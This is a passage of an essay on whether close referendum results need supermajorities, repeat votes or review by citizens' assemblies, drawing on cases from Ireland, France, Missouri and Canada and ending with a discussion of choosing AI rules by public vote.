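The political scientist Matt Qvortrup and the legal scholar Leah Trueblood argue in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (2023) that a simple majority is not enough in a binding referendum on a constitutional question, because the result is hard to reverse. Voters can remove a disappointing government at the next election, but no repeat of a referendum is scheduled, and its result may bind people who were not yet born. The losers of a referendum also usually get nothing, whereas an election can produce a coalition or divide power between two chambers.

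Qvortrup and Trueblood also reply to the argument from equality. Following Charles Beitz, they hold that political equality concerns people's standing in a community, which equal votes do not always protect. A constitution determines that standing, so amending it should take wider agreement than changing a policy. They think a turnout quorum is always defensible in these referendums, but the case for further requirements depends on the country. A deeply divided society, for example, might require a majority in each of its communities.

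On this view, the 520 may well be a large enough majority for the ban to be legitimate. Everybody voted, so the result would meet any turnout quorum, and another vote could lift the ban. The argument would count against the ban if the 520 had written it into a constitution, or if the two sides were separate religious communities.

Qvortrup and Trueblood say it would be contradictory to want irreversible referendums without special majorities. But a country could also resolve the contradiction by making the results easier to revisit. A higher threshold for changing a constitution protects whatever is already in it, which may not have had that much support itself. Ireland's 1937 constitution, which 56.5% of voters approved, prohibited divorce. If later amendments had required 60%, removing the prohibition would have taken a larger share of the vote than the constitution itself received.

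The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, takes a different view from Qvortrup and Trueblood. Its *Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, which they quote, advises against a turnout quorum because a quorum treats people who stay at home like people who vote no. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 eligible voters want a change, 250 oppose it, and at least half of eligible voters must take part. If all 550 vote, the change passes by 300 to 250. If the 250 opponents stay at home, turnout is 30% and the change fails, so they do better by not voting.

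Qvortrup and Trueblood reply that a proposal that fails for lack of turnout has not suffered the same political defeat as one that voters reject. They add that staying away can be meaningful, as in Northern Ireland in 1973, when almost 99% of the nationalist community boycotted a referendum. That is true, but the incentive to stay at home remains. An approval quorum removes that incentive by requiring a minimum share of registered voters to support the change. If the change needed 300 votes in favour and more votes for than against, the 250 would gain nothing by abstaining.

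The Commission also advises against approval quorums, because they may create a difficult political situation when most voters support a change but it misses the quorum. Qvortrup and Trueblood consider that situation manageable, and much less dangerous than a dispute after the vote about what counts as a majority. Switzerland requires a majority of cantons as well as of voters for some proposals. Of 413 Swiss referendums between 1866 and 2015, 228 failed, but only nine of them because of this double requirement. The figures are reassuring, though they leave out any proposals that campaigners abandoned because they expected too few cantons to agree.

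Qvortrup and Trueblood present the code as advice against special majorities in general. But the two recommendations they quote concern turnout and the share of registered voters. Neither covers a rule that requires 60% of the votes cast.

### Whether a 60% rule denies equal protection

Opponents of 60% rules in the United States have also argued that they give some votes more weight than others, and so violate the Constitution's requirement that states give everyone the equal protection of the laws. The US Supreme Court upheld such a rule in *Gordon v. Lance* (1971). Qvortrup and Trueblood report that American courts struck down such rules on this ground, but their source dates from 1970.

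A school board in Roane County, West Virginia, asked voters to let it borrow money for school buildings. About 51.5% agreed, but state law required 60%. West Virginia's highest court held that the rule violated equal protection, and the US Supreme Court reversed, 7 to 2. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that nothing in the Constitution requires a majority to prevail on every issue. The rule did not single out any identifiable group, since people who wanted to borrow for schools had only that opinion in common. Burger contrasted it with a rule in Akron, Ohio, that required a referendum for laws against racial discrimination in housing but not for most other laws. The Supreme Court left open whether a state could require unanimity or give a veto to a very small group.

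In the terms of May's theorem, the court insisted on anonymity but did not require neutrality. Its ruling therefore shows that a 60% rule is constitutional, but leaves open whether it is fair. It is also harder to distinguish a group from an opinion in the case of assisted dying, because a 60% rule that applied only to lifting the ban would mainly burden terminally ill patients. They are an identifiable group, although any of the 1,000 might one day join it.

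Burger gave another reason, which depends on reversibility. People who vote to borrow commit future taxpayers, including children and the unborn, so a state may reasonably make borrowing harder. But a failed vote could also do irreversible harm to the children of Roane County, because a later vote could not give them back the years they had spent in bad school buildings.

### Thresholds in practice

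In 2006 Montenegro voted on whether to leave its union with Serbia. The European Union had pressed for a rule requiring 55% of the vote for independence and a turnout of at least half. Independence got 55.5%, about 2,000 votes more than necessary, and Serbia recognised the new state within a month. This supports the view that people accept a threshold more readily when they know it in advance. If support had been 54%, though, Montenegro would have stayed in a union that most Montenegrin voters had chosen to leave.

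| Vote | Share required | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro, independence, 2006 | 55% | 55.5% | Passed |
| British Columbia, new electoral system, 2005 | 60% | 57.7% | Failed |
| Florida, 60% rule for amendments, 2006 | Over 50% | 57.8% | Passed |
| Florida, right to abortion, 2024 | 60% | 57.2% | Failed |

British Columbia's electoral reform also needed a majority in 60% of the constituencies, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79. The province voted again in 2009 under the same thresholds, and support fell to 39%. Defenders of the 60% rule can say that it stopped a passing enthusiasm from causing a lasting change. But the 2009 voters had never used the new system. If it had passed in 2005 and they had got used to it, they might have defended it as the status quo.

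Florida requires 60% of the vote to amend its constitution, but voters adopted that rule in 2006 with only 57.8%. In November 2024, an amendment to protect abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb won almost the same share, 57.2%, and failed, so a ban after six weeks of pregnancy remained in force. Repealing the 60% rule would now take 60% as well.

A proposed amendment in California, ACA 13, would have prevented this sort of mismatch. A citizens' initiative that raised the vote share needed to pass future measures would itself have had to win that share. The proposal has an obvious appeal because it stops a majority from imposing a standard it couldn't meet, but it also favours the existing rule. If 58% of people sincerely think that constitutional changes should require 60%, it is not obvious that the other 42% should prevail.

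Californians never voted on ACA 13 because the California Legislature's *Assembly Constitutional Amendment No. 21* (2026) withdrew it from the November ballot in June 2026. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, an anti-tax group, welcomed the removal in *Taxpayers Win in Sacramento with Unprecedented Support for Two-Thirds Vote Requirement* (2026) and called ACA 13 a "poison pill." The group had also sponsored Proposition 43, which would have required two-thirds support for local taxes that citizens propose for specific services, such as education or wildfire prevention. Voters rejected it, as Yu (2026) reports in *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*. A local tax for a specific service therefore still needs two-thirds support if local officials put it on the ballot, but only a simple majority if citizens do.

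Voters in North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah also rejected proposed 60% thresholds that month, all by double-digit margins (Sabino, 2026, *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*). In August, only 19.7% of Missouri voters had supported a rule requiring an initiative to win in each of the state's eight congressional districts (Winger, 2026, *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives*). If the districts had equal size and turnout, half of the voters in one district, about 6% of the state's total, could have blocked a change that everyone else wanted.

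These defeats don't show that people dislike supermajority rules in principle, since most Florida voters had supported one. Sabino explains that new restrictions on initiatives came mainly from Republican-run states where voters had used initiatives to pass progressive measures, such as abortion rights and expanded public health insurance. Voters could therefore suspect that legislators had chosen the threshold to stop particular proposals.

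### Canada's "clear majority"

Canada's Clarity Act of 2000 bars the federal government from negotiating a province's departure unless the House of Commons finds that a clear majority voted for it on a clear question. The Act doesn't define a clear majority as a percentage, but requires the House to consider the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it thinks relevant. In 1995, Quebec had voted against becoming a sovereign country by 50.6% to 49.4%. The Supreme Court of Canada advised in 1998 that a clear majority for secession, on a clear question, would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate. Quebec's legislature responded to the Act with a law under which half of the valid votes plus one is enough.

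If Quebec voted 52% to leave, the federal and provincial legislatures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same result. Qvortrup and Trueblood cite the debates about the Act as an example of the disputes they most want to avoid. Because the Act sets no figure, the House can treat 52% on a very high turnout differently from 52% on a low one. But Canada could have written a rule combining margin and turnout into the Act. Instead, the House would set the standard after seeing the result, and most of its members represent the provinces Quebec would be leaving.

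The Act had little bearing on Alberta's vote in October 2026. The vote was not binding, and people chose between remaining in Canada and starting the legal process towards a binding referendum on separation (Cournoyer, *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*, 2026). About 75% chose to stay, according to preliminary results (CTV News, *‘I will honour this mandate’*, 2026). With no majority for separation, the House had nothing to assess. Even if the separatist option had won, there would probably have been no duty to negotiate, because the Act requires a question that asks voters directly whether the province should leave. The Act's test would have applied to the second referendum.

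### Second votes, delays and expiry dates

A community that distrusts a single close result can vote again instead of demanding a larger majority. Results vary from one vote to the next because of turnout, the news and the quality of the campaigns. Suppose that each result varies independently around the proposal's average support, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The table shows how likely the proposal is to pass under various rules.

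| Average support | Wins a single vote | Wins two votes in a row | Wins at least two of three | Wins at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 25% | 6% | 16% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 88% |
| 52% | 75% | 56% | 84% | 98% |
| 55% | 95% | 91% | 99% | Over 99% |

Requiring two wins in a row favours the status quo, since a proposal with exactly half of the public behind it fails three times out of four. But it rarely blocks a clearly popular proposal. A proposal with 55% average support would win both votes 91% of the time, but would reach 60% in a single vote only about 5% of the time.

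Deciding by two wins out of three favors neither option and follows average opinion more reliably than a single vote. If the 1,000 used this rule, the ban would need one more win and its opponents would need two. But each extra vote costs money, and the service has to follow one policy or the other until the voting ends.

A delay before a decision takes effect can reduce the harm without changing who wins. The health service could start the ban after six months and let patients it had already accepted go ahead. That would spare the people with the firmest plans, though supporters of the ban would object to every death in the meantime.

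An expiry date requires the supporters of a change to call and win another vote to keep it. If the ban lapsed after three years unless a majority renewed it, the doctor would not have to organise a campaign to get the service back. People could also use the three years to find out, for example, how many patients had travelled elsewhere to die.

Temporary measures can also become permanent. California's voters approved a temporary tax on high incomes in 2012, extended it in 2016 and made it permanent in November 2026, with nearly 59% in favour in early results (Echelman, 2026, *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions*). Because the original tax was temporary, its supporters had to win two more votes to keep it, though an opponent might say that the expiry date had only made it easier to introduce.

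### Divorce, assisted dying and abortion

In 1986, 63.5% of Irish voters chose to keep the constitutional ban on divorce. In 1995, 50.3% voted to remove it, a margin of 9,114 votes out of about 1.6 million. A week before the second vote, the Irish Supreme Court ruled that the government was acting unconstitutionally by spending public money to promote a yes vote. With such a small margin, Des Hanafin, a campaigner against divorce, had reason to challenge the result, but the courts upheld it because he had not shown that the spending had changed the outcome.

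In 2019, 82.1% voted to remove from the constitution the rule on how long couples must live apart before divorcing. The vote wasn't on divorce itself, but few people who still wanted to ban it would have voted to make it easier to obtain. Many more people evidently accepted the 1995 result by then than had voted for it. They may have changed their minds after living with divorce, or younger voters may have replaced older opponents. A 60% rule would have kept the ban in 1995, and the country would not have had the experience of living with legal divorce.

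In Slovenia, about 55% of voters supported assisted dying in a consultative referendum in 2024, but a year later voters narrowly rejected the resulting law. The coalition that forced the second vote included conservative groups, doctors' associations and the Roman Catholic Church, according to Evangelicals Now's *Slovenians vote against assisted suicide*.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Suppose that 550 people out of 1,000 support assisted dying in general, but 90 of them think a particular law has inadequate safeguards. The general question passes by 550 to 450, and the law fails by 540 to 460, although nobody has changed their mind. The people who turn out may also differ from one vote to the next. A detailed law is a better reason for a second vote than the losers' wish for another chance. The subsequent one-year bar on related legislation is harder to defend,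 because it could also delay a version with the safeguards those 90 people wanted.

Missouri voted twice on much the same question. In 2024, 51.6% approved a constitutional right to abortion. Republican legislators argued that voters had not understood what they were approving, and put a new ban, with some exceptions, on the 2026 ballot. About 55% rejected it (Spoerre, 2026, *Missouri rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they’re not giving up*). Opponents can always claim that a narrow majority was confused, but that is much harder to argue after a larger majority has confirmed the result, so the legislators' challenge strengthened the decision they had hoped to reverse.

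On the same day, Missourians approved Amendment 6 by 20 points. Spoerre explains that legislators must now get 80% support in both chambers before they can ask voters to change a citizen-initiated constitutional amendment. Kellogg (2026) reports in *Missouri passes Amendment 6, making it harder for lawmakers to change citizen-led initiatives* that legislators now also need another public vote to change or repeal a law that citizens passed.

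Amendment 6 entrenches the abortion result, since 21% of the members of one chamber can now prevent legislators from calling another vote. But it doesn't raise the share of the public vote needed for a change. Opponents of abortion could still try to collect signatures for their own initiative, which would need only a simple majority to pass. This leaves them much better off than a 60% rule for repeal would.

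### Who gains from repetition, and when it should stop

Repeated votes can be unfair. The last column of the table shows that a proposal with 48% average support has a 58% chance of winning at least one of three votes. If its supporters can keep calling votes until they win, and nobody can reopen the question afterwards, they will probably defeat an opposed majority. So a fair system has to let either side bring the question back on the same terms.

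Equal terms may still favour the side with more money. The campaign for abortion rights in Missouri spent about $30 million in 2024 and raised more than $30 million in 2026 to keep what it had won. Ed Lewis, a Republican state representative, expected the fight over citizens' initiatives to continue, "forcing the other side to just spend their money over and over again." Repeated votes also favour groups that can wait, such as churches and political parties, over patients who can't.

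No fixed number of votes should settle the question permanently, because that would entrench whichever side won last. Good reasons to vote again include a new proposal, important new evidence, a serious flaw in the last campaign, or enough time for the electorate to have changed. A wide margin is a reason to wait longer, since another vote would probably have the same result. After Alberta's vote, the premier, Danielle Smith, promised not to call another referendum on separation while she was in office. The promise was reasonable because three-quarters of voters wanted to stay, but it doesn't bind her successors.

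It would be better to fix the interval before the first vote and apply it whoever wins. The interval could also depend on the margin. A community might allow a new vote after two years if the sides were within five percentage points of each other, and after ten years otherwise. It could then vote again after two years on the ban on assisted dying, which won by four points, or on a decision to continue that had won as narrowly. The losers could not bring the next vote forward by refusing to comply. The winners would have a reason to write the ban's rules with the other 480 in mind, since they would soon need to win again.

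## Review by citizens' assemblies

A second vote on the ban would achieve little if the 1,000 voters had the same leaflets, fears and two options as before. A citizens' assembly gives a small part of the public time to examine the question. Organisers select its members at random, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and recommend what to do.

### How a review works

Organisers start by inviting people at random. The Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie, a French assembly on the end of life, recruited its 184 members by calling randomly generated phone numbers. Many people decline, and those who accept may differ from those who don't, so organisers also balance the sample. The French recruiters sought a mix of sex, age, region, type of area, education and occupation. They did not select for opinions about assisted dying, so the assembly could have resembled the country in all six respects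 and still contained too many people from one side.

The members then hear evidence. Over 27 days, the French convention heard more than sixty speakers, including doctors, a Catholic archbishop, the chief rabbi, the head of a right-to-die association, and people with experience of assisted dying in Belgium, Switzerland and Oregon. Fact-checkers answered questions during the sessions. Facilitators ran discussions in groups of two, ten, thirty and sixty. At first the organisers reshuffled the groups at random for each session. Later, members with similar opinions worked together to write out their case.

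Most assemblies finish with a vote, which can itself produce a narrow majority. In Ireland's assembly on abortion, members discussed and amended the ballot papers, then voted in secret, and a former returning officer oversaw the count (Citizens' Assembly, 2017). Under the rules printed on *Ballot 1*, a majority decided whether to keep the existing law and end the process or go on to the next question.

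The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which does not produce a joint recommendation. Participants go through similar stages of evidence and discussion, but they answer a confidential questionnaire before and after. Researchers can then see how participants' opinions changed and compare their answers with those of people who answered the same questions without taking part.

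An assembly's recommendation usually has no legal force, so a parliament or the voters must decide what to do with it. Before a public vote, an assembly can improve the question and inform the voters, but it can't respond to a narrow margin. After a close vote, it can investigate why the public divided as it did, though the winners may suspect that its real purpose is to take their victory away. An assembly with the power to send a question back could make the public vote again but could not replace the public's answer with its own. Similarly, the French president can require parliament to reconsider a bill.

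### Ireland's assembly on abortion

From 1983, Article 40.3.3 of the Irish constitution gave a fetus a right to life equal to the pregnant woman's, which prevented the parliament, the Oireachtas, from legalising most abortions. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, considered the article between October 2016 and April 2017 (Oireachtas, 2017).

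| Question | Result | Winning share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Article 40.3.3 in full? | 79 to 12 against | 87% |
| Replace or amend it, or delete it? | 50 to 39 for replacing or amending it | 56% |
| What should replace it? | 51 to 38 for a clause authorising parliament to legislate | 57% |
| Allow abortion without restriction as to reasons? | In favour | 64% |

The two close votes concerned how to write the constitution. Almost nine in ten members wanted to change the article, but someone who saw only the 50 to 39 result might think the assembly was nearly evenly divided on abortion. Campaigners had been demanding the article's repeal, and the vote to replace it caused confusion and criticism, partly because members voted on the questions in sequence (I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*).

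Of the 64% of members who would allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, 48% voted for a limit of 12 weeks of pregnancy, 44% for 22 weeks and 8% for no limit. These groups made up about 31%, 28% and 5% of the whole assembly, and the other 36% opposed allowing abortion on those terms. If each member preferred the policies closest to her own, a 12-week limit would have beaten a 22-week limit by 67% to 33%, and would have beaten not allowing abortion on those terms by 64% to 36%. Ireland later adopted the 12-week limit.

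In December 2017 a parliamentary committee that had studied the assembly's report concluded that the article should be repealed (Oireachtas, 2017). In May 2018 people voted on whether to replace it with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law, according to the Department of Housing's *Referendum results on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*. This was close to what the assembly had recommended by 51 votes to 38. The proposal passed by 66.4% to 33.6% on a turnout of 64%, The Irish Times reported.

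The Yes side had led every poll of the campaign (The Journal's *It's Yes*), so the assembly may have done less to create this majority than to show politicians how much change voters would accept. It did not reconcile opponents of abortion, and the Pro Life Campaign called it unbalanced (Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*), but opponents did have a year to persuade other voters. Yes won by more than 700,000 votes, so the Irish case is little guide to what an assembly can do when the public is split 52 to 48.

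### France's convention on the end of life

The French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, asked the convention whether the country's rules on the end of life met people's needs. In the members' first vote, in February 2023, 75% favoured allowing assisted dying and 19% opposed it (Le Quotidien du Médecin). By the final votes that April, 76% were in favour and 23% against. So the last three sessions moved some undecided members, mostly towards the opposition, but hardly changed the size of the majority. The members did not vote at the start, so the figures don't show what the earlier sessions changed.

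Between 92% and 94% of the members supported proposals to make palliative care more widely available, but they agreed less about what form assisted dying should take. The most popular option, with 40%, would let patients choose between taking a lethal drug themselves and having someone else administer it. Another 28% wanted to let someone else administer it only in exceptional cases. Jean-Noël Jourdan, a member of the convention, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that 184 citizens could not agree on a single position.

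Parliament took another three years. The Senate rejected the resulting bill three times and a joint committee of the two houses failed to find a compromise, so the Assemblée nationale used its power to decide alone. On 15 July 2026 it passed the bill by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions (Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026)). Supporters cast 54.7% of the votes for and against, or 51.9% with abstentions included. This was a much narrower majority than the three-to-one majority in the convention.

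Patients must take the drug themselves unless they are physically unable to (Hürriyet Daily News' *France gives final approval to assisted-dying bill*). This rule is closer to the option that 28% of the convention supported than to the one that 40% supported. The convention influenced the law but did not dictate it, and its organisers claimed no larger role for it. Claire Thoury, president of the advisory council that hosted it, said that such conventions replace neither parliament nor political decisions (CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026)).

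The Constitutional Council upheld the assisted dying law on 14 August with some reservations (RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026)), and it appeared in the official journal five days later (RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français* (2026)). One reservation lets a whole institution refuse to provide assisted dying if patients have a local alternative. The law will apply from January 2027, but it needs implementing decrees, which an opponent promised in July to challenge in court (Blick's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur en janvier* (2026)). By 2 December the government had drafted a decree covering the procedure from a patient's request to the review after her death, and pharmacists' right to refuse on grounds of conscience (Robillard (2026), in *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir*).

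### What deliberation changes

Controlled studies give better evidence of how discussion affects opinions than either national case. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, while a control group answered the same questionnaires without joining the discussions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports that Republicans and Democrats who deliberated moved closer together on policy and felt less hostile towards each other.

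Discussion can also make people's views more extreme, as David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had small groups in two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss subjects such as climate change and same-sex civil unions. People talked mainly to others who shared their politics. A review of the health service vote would therefore need members from both sides at every table, and probably facilitators and balanced evidence too.

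Even a well-run discussion may not widen a narrow majority. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) examined whether deliberation brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in one order, such as from strict to permissive, so that each person likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. This rules out voting cycles, which need at least three options. The researchers measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit a common order, before and after deliberative polls.

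Suppose an assembly of 100 considers stopping assisted dying, allowing it with stricter checks, or continuing as now.

| Ranking, best to worst | Members before discussion | Members after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, stricter checks, continue | 35 | 35 |
| Stricter checks, continue, stop | 33 | 33 |
| Continue, stop, stricter checks | 32 | 12 |
| Continue, stricter checks, stop | 0 | 20 |

Before the discussion, stopping beats stricter checks by 67 to 33, stricter checks beat continuing by 68 to 32, and continuing beats stopping by 65 to 35, so each option loses to another. Twenty members then come to prefer stricter checks to stopping, though nobody's favourite changes. The share of members whose rankings fit the order from strict to permissive rises from 68% to 88%. Stricter checks now beat stopping by 53 to 47 and still beat continuing.

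List and his colleagues found that deliberation brought preferences closer to single-peakedness, especially among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase. People in a deliberative poll may therefore come to agree on what the dispute is about while remaining just as divided over which option to choose. The shift toward single-peakedness was smaller on prominent issues, which people had presumably thought about already, so it might be modest for assisted dying.

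Most people never attend an assembly, so a review also has to affect those who only hear about it. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have studied ballot measures for several days and written statements for the official pamphlet that every voter receives. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil et al., 2018) found that reading these statements changed what people knew and how they intended to vote.

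An assembly does not always make people who did not take part more willing to accept a decision. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere ran a survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium for *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023). Compared with an ordinary decision by representatives, political support was higher when the government adopted an assembly's recommendations in full, but lower when it did not adopt them. A health service that held a review and then ignored it could therefore have less support than if it had held none, even if the margin of the original vote had already made the losers reluctant to accept the result.

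### What a sample of 100 can show

Supporters of the ban might ask why anyone should listen to an assembly of 100 when 1,000 people have already voted. As a measure of public opinion, the assembly is certainly inferior. If the public is evenly split and a simple random sample contains 100 people, the 95% range for the number on one side is about

50 ± 1.96 × √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50 ± 9.8.

If a large population were evenly split on a question, a randomly selected assembly of 100 people would still produce a lead of at least 55 to 45, for one side or the other, about 37% of the time. A 55 to 45 vote therefore doesn't identify which side has the majority among the public. An assembly would need about 2,400 members to measure public opinion to within two percentage points either way, with 95% confidence.

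An Irish exit poll illustrates how sample size affects accuracy. Ipsos MRBI (2018) questioned 4,501 people as they left polling stations and estimated that 67.65% had voted Yes; the official figure was 66.40%. The 95% range for a simple random sample of that size is about 1.4 points either way, so the estimate was about as accurate as expected. For a sample of 99, the range is almost seven times as wide.

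A larger assembly would still be misleading if one side were more willing to join. Suppose 6% of the people who want to continue assisted dying accept an invitation, but only 5% of those who want to stop it. An evenly divided public would then produce an assembly with about 54.5% in favour of continuing, whether it had 100 members or 10,000. Balancing the assembly by age and education would correct this only to the extent that they explain the difference in willingness to join.

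When an assembly of 100 divides 55 to 45, it is hard to tell what most of the public would think if they were well informed, since a different random hundred might have heard the same evidence and divided 48 to 52. Condorcet's formula doesn't help, because it requires members to judge independently, which they don't after spending weeks together.

Changes of mind within the assembly can be better evidence. Suppose that 20 members move from supporting the ban to opposing it and only four move the other way. If each person who switched were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than two in a thousand assemblies. This suggests that something in the process moved people, but it could have been a good argument or a persuasive speaker whom many of them happened to hear. A deliberative poll with a control group and several separate discussion groups could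 help distinguish between these explanations.

The members' reasons may be more useful still. Members might report that both sides accept the need for better palliative care, as the French convention did. They might also discover that 60 of the 520 voted to stop only because the service lets one doctor approve a request, and would accept assisted dying if two doctors had to approve it. A proposal with that safeguard might then win by 540 to 460. The assembly's own vote could not prove this, but the 1,000 could vote on the new proposal.

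### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) against giving citizens' assemblies the power to decide for everyone, because people who took no part would have to defer blindly to conclusions that nobody had persuaded them to accept. She thinks citizens govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws as reasonable, which requires persuading one another. An assembly may reach a better answer sooner, but it doesn't change the views of the rest of the public.

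Lafont points out a conflict between two virtues that supporters claim for assemblies: that the members resemble the public and that they are better informed. The members' views resemble the public's when they arrive, but may not by the time they vote if the evidence has changed their minds. A citizen who disagrees with the assembly's majority also has no special reason to trust it. If the members vote 55 to 45 against the ban, the 45 may well be the people who share the values of a citizen who supports it.

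The fact that people already defer to parliaments and juries is a weak reason to defer to a citizens' assembly, because voters can remove their representatives, and a jury usually decides what one defendant did, not a rule for everyone. Mark Warren and John Gastil make a more promising argument in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (2015). Nobody has time to study every question, they argue, and trusting a panel of ordinary citizens need not be blind if there is good reason to think the panel is well informed and impartial. This argument works well for facts, such as how often relatives put pressure on patients. It is much less clear that a voter could reasonably let an assembly decide for her whether helping someone to die is wrong.

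Fishkin's defence of deliberative polls starts from the claim that ordinary public opinion often consists of quick answers to questions people have barely considered. Following such opinions may not be self-government. This argument is fair for an obscure tax measure but weaker for a vote on assisted dying, which many of the 1,000 will have thought about at a parent's bedside.

Lafont supports using assemblies to start a public debate or to challenge a majority's view, as long as the rest of the public can answer. Her objection is therefore weak against the Irish process, which ended in a referendum. It would be very strong against an assembly that could cancel the ban by itself, because 55 people could then overrule 520.

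### Reviewing the 520–480 vote

Before a vote, the health service could adopt a rule that a close result automatically triggers a review. Suppose the rule applies when neither side gets more than 525 of the 1,000 votes. A vote of 520 to 480 would then go to an assembly of 100 randomly chosen voters.

Letting that assembly decide whether to hold a second vote would be a mistake. Its members could vote on reopening the question according to how they had voted on the ban, and the result would then depend heavily on chance. About 30% of random samples of 100 from these 1,000 voters would contain more opponents of the ban than supporters, and about 8% would be evenly split. It would be better for a second vote to follow in any case. The assembly would question witnesses and send everyone a short report with the best arguments on each side.

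The rule must also apply to narrow wins and narrow losses alike. The table shows the ban's chance of passing if, as before, results vary independently with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The calculation treats the second result as final and, to isolate the effect of the rule, supposes that the report changes nobody's mind.

| Average support for the ban | One vote only | Second vote after any close result | Second vote only if the ban narrowly passes |
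|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 25% | 19% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 52% | 75% | 81% | 67% |
| 55% | 95% | 98% | 94% |

If the rule applies to narrow victories for either side, it favours neither option and makes the side with more support on average somewhat more likely to win. If it applies only to narrow victories for the ban, it favours the existing service, much as a supermajority rule does. Either way, the benefit from voting again is modest, so the case for a review must rest mainly on better information.

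Like any threshold, this one is partly arbitrary. A result of 525 to 475 leads to a review, while an almost identical result of 526 to 474 doesn't. The consequences are less serious than at a 60% threshold, because crossing the line makes the first result final but doesn't reverse it. The service could also avoid a sharp cutoff by holding a public draw to decide whether a review takes place. The chance of a review might be 100% after a tie and fall steadily to zero at a margin of 100 votes. The ban's margin of 40 would give a 60% chance, and one person switching sides would change that by only two percentage points. But it might be hard to explain to the 480 on the losing side that they had missed a review through bad luck.

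Strategic voting is a bigger problem if the review can add options. Suppose a voter most wants stricter checks, but prefers a ban to continuing as now. She expects the ban to win by 540 to 460. If she and 14 others like her vote to continue, the result will be 525 to 475, and the assembly may put stricter checks on the second ballot. The first count would then misstate which of the two original options these 15 people prefer.

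Limiting the second ballot to the original two options removes that incentive, but prevents the assembly from proposing a compromise that most people would prefer. It would be better for an assembly to work out the options before the first vote, as the Irish one helped to do, and for the later review to cover only evidence and arguments. Some people might still take the first vote less seriously, or stay at home, because they expect another. But a voter who cares only about stopping or continuing would have no reason to vote against her own side, since every extra vote moves it closer to an outright win.

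The service also needs a policy for patients who are dying during the review. Suspending the ban would reward the losing side for coming close, and enforcing it would deny some patients a choice that the second vote might restore. Neither policy is satisfactory for long. The French convention met for almost four months, and Ireland's referendum came 19 months after its assembly began work on abortion. A review could be much quicker if the service recruited the assembly and arranged witnesses before the first vote, though it would have to pay for these preparations even if a clear result made them unnecessary.

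## Setting moral rules for AI systems by vote

Suppose the health service gives patients an AI assistant that answers questions and makes bookings, and the 1,000 vote 520 to 480 that it must not help anyone arrange an assisted death abroad. This rule raises the same questions as the ban on assisted dying, as well as new ones. The assistant will apply the rule in every conversation, and no doctor can quietly make an exception. Engineers also have to train the assistant to follow the result, and the trained assistant may not reflect how close the vote was.

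Companies that develop AI models make such choices for far more than 1,000 people. Researchers call the task of making a model act on suitable values "alignment". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 argument that the task is to find principles that "are widely held to be fair", rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People might accept the result of a fair process even if they disagree with the principles it produces.

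This argument holds even if moral questions have right answers. One of the 480 might have discovered the truth about assisted dying, but she could not prove it to everyone else, and building her view into an assistant that everyone uses would impose it on them. One alternative is to look for rules that people already accept for different reasons. Both sides might agree, for example, that the assistant must never lie about a prognosis or urge a patient to die. Another alternative is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or circumstances. Someone who might turn out to be a dying patient who wants help, or a frail one whose relatives want her to die, would take seriously both the danger of being refused help and the danger of being pressured to die, but she would still have to judge which was worse. If neither method settles the question, the obvious next step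 is to count people's views, and the count may be 520 to 480.

### Whether public input can justify a constraint

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting experts on ethics choose an AI's constraints with letting the people it will affect choose them. They argue that moral uncertainty leaves a gap in the case for any constraint. If we knew that helping to arrange an assisted death was wrong, that would be reason enough to forbid it. But we don't know whether it is wrong, whether there is a single right answer, or how we would recognise it. Supporters of public input hope that a democratic procedure can fill the gap.

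Some supporters of voting expect it to produce better rules. Experts may overlook groups unlike themselves, and those groups can defend their own interests if they have a say. Supporters can also appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that, under certain conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. Steingrüber and Baum reply that a panel of experts could have the same advantage. They add that relying on a right answer is hard to reconcile with an argument that began from doubt about whether there is one.

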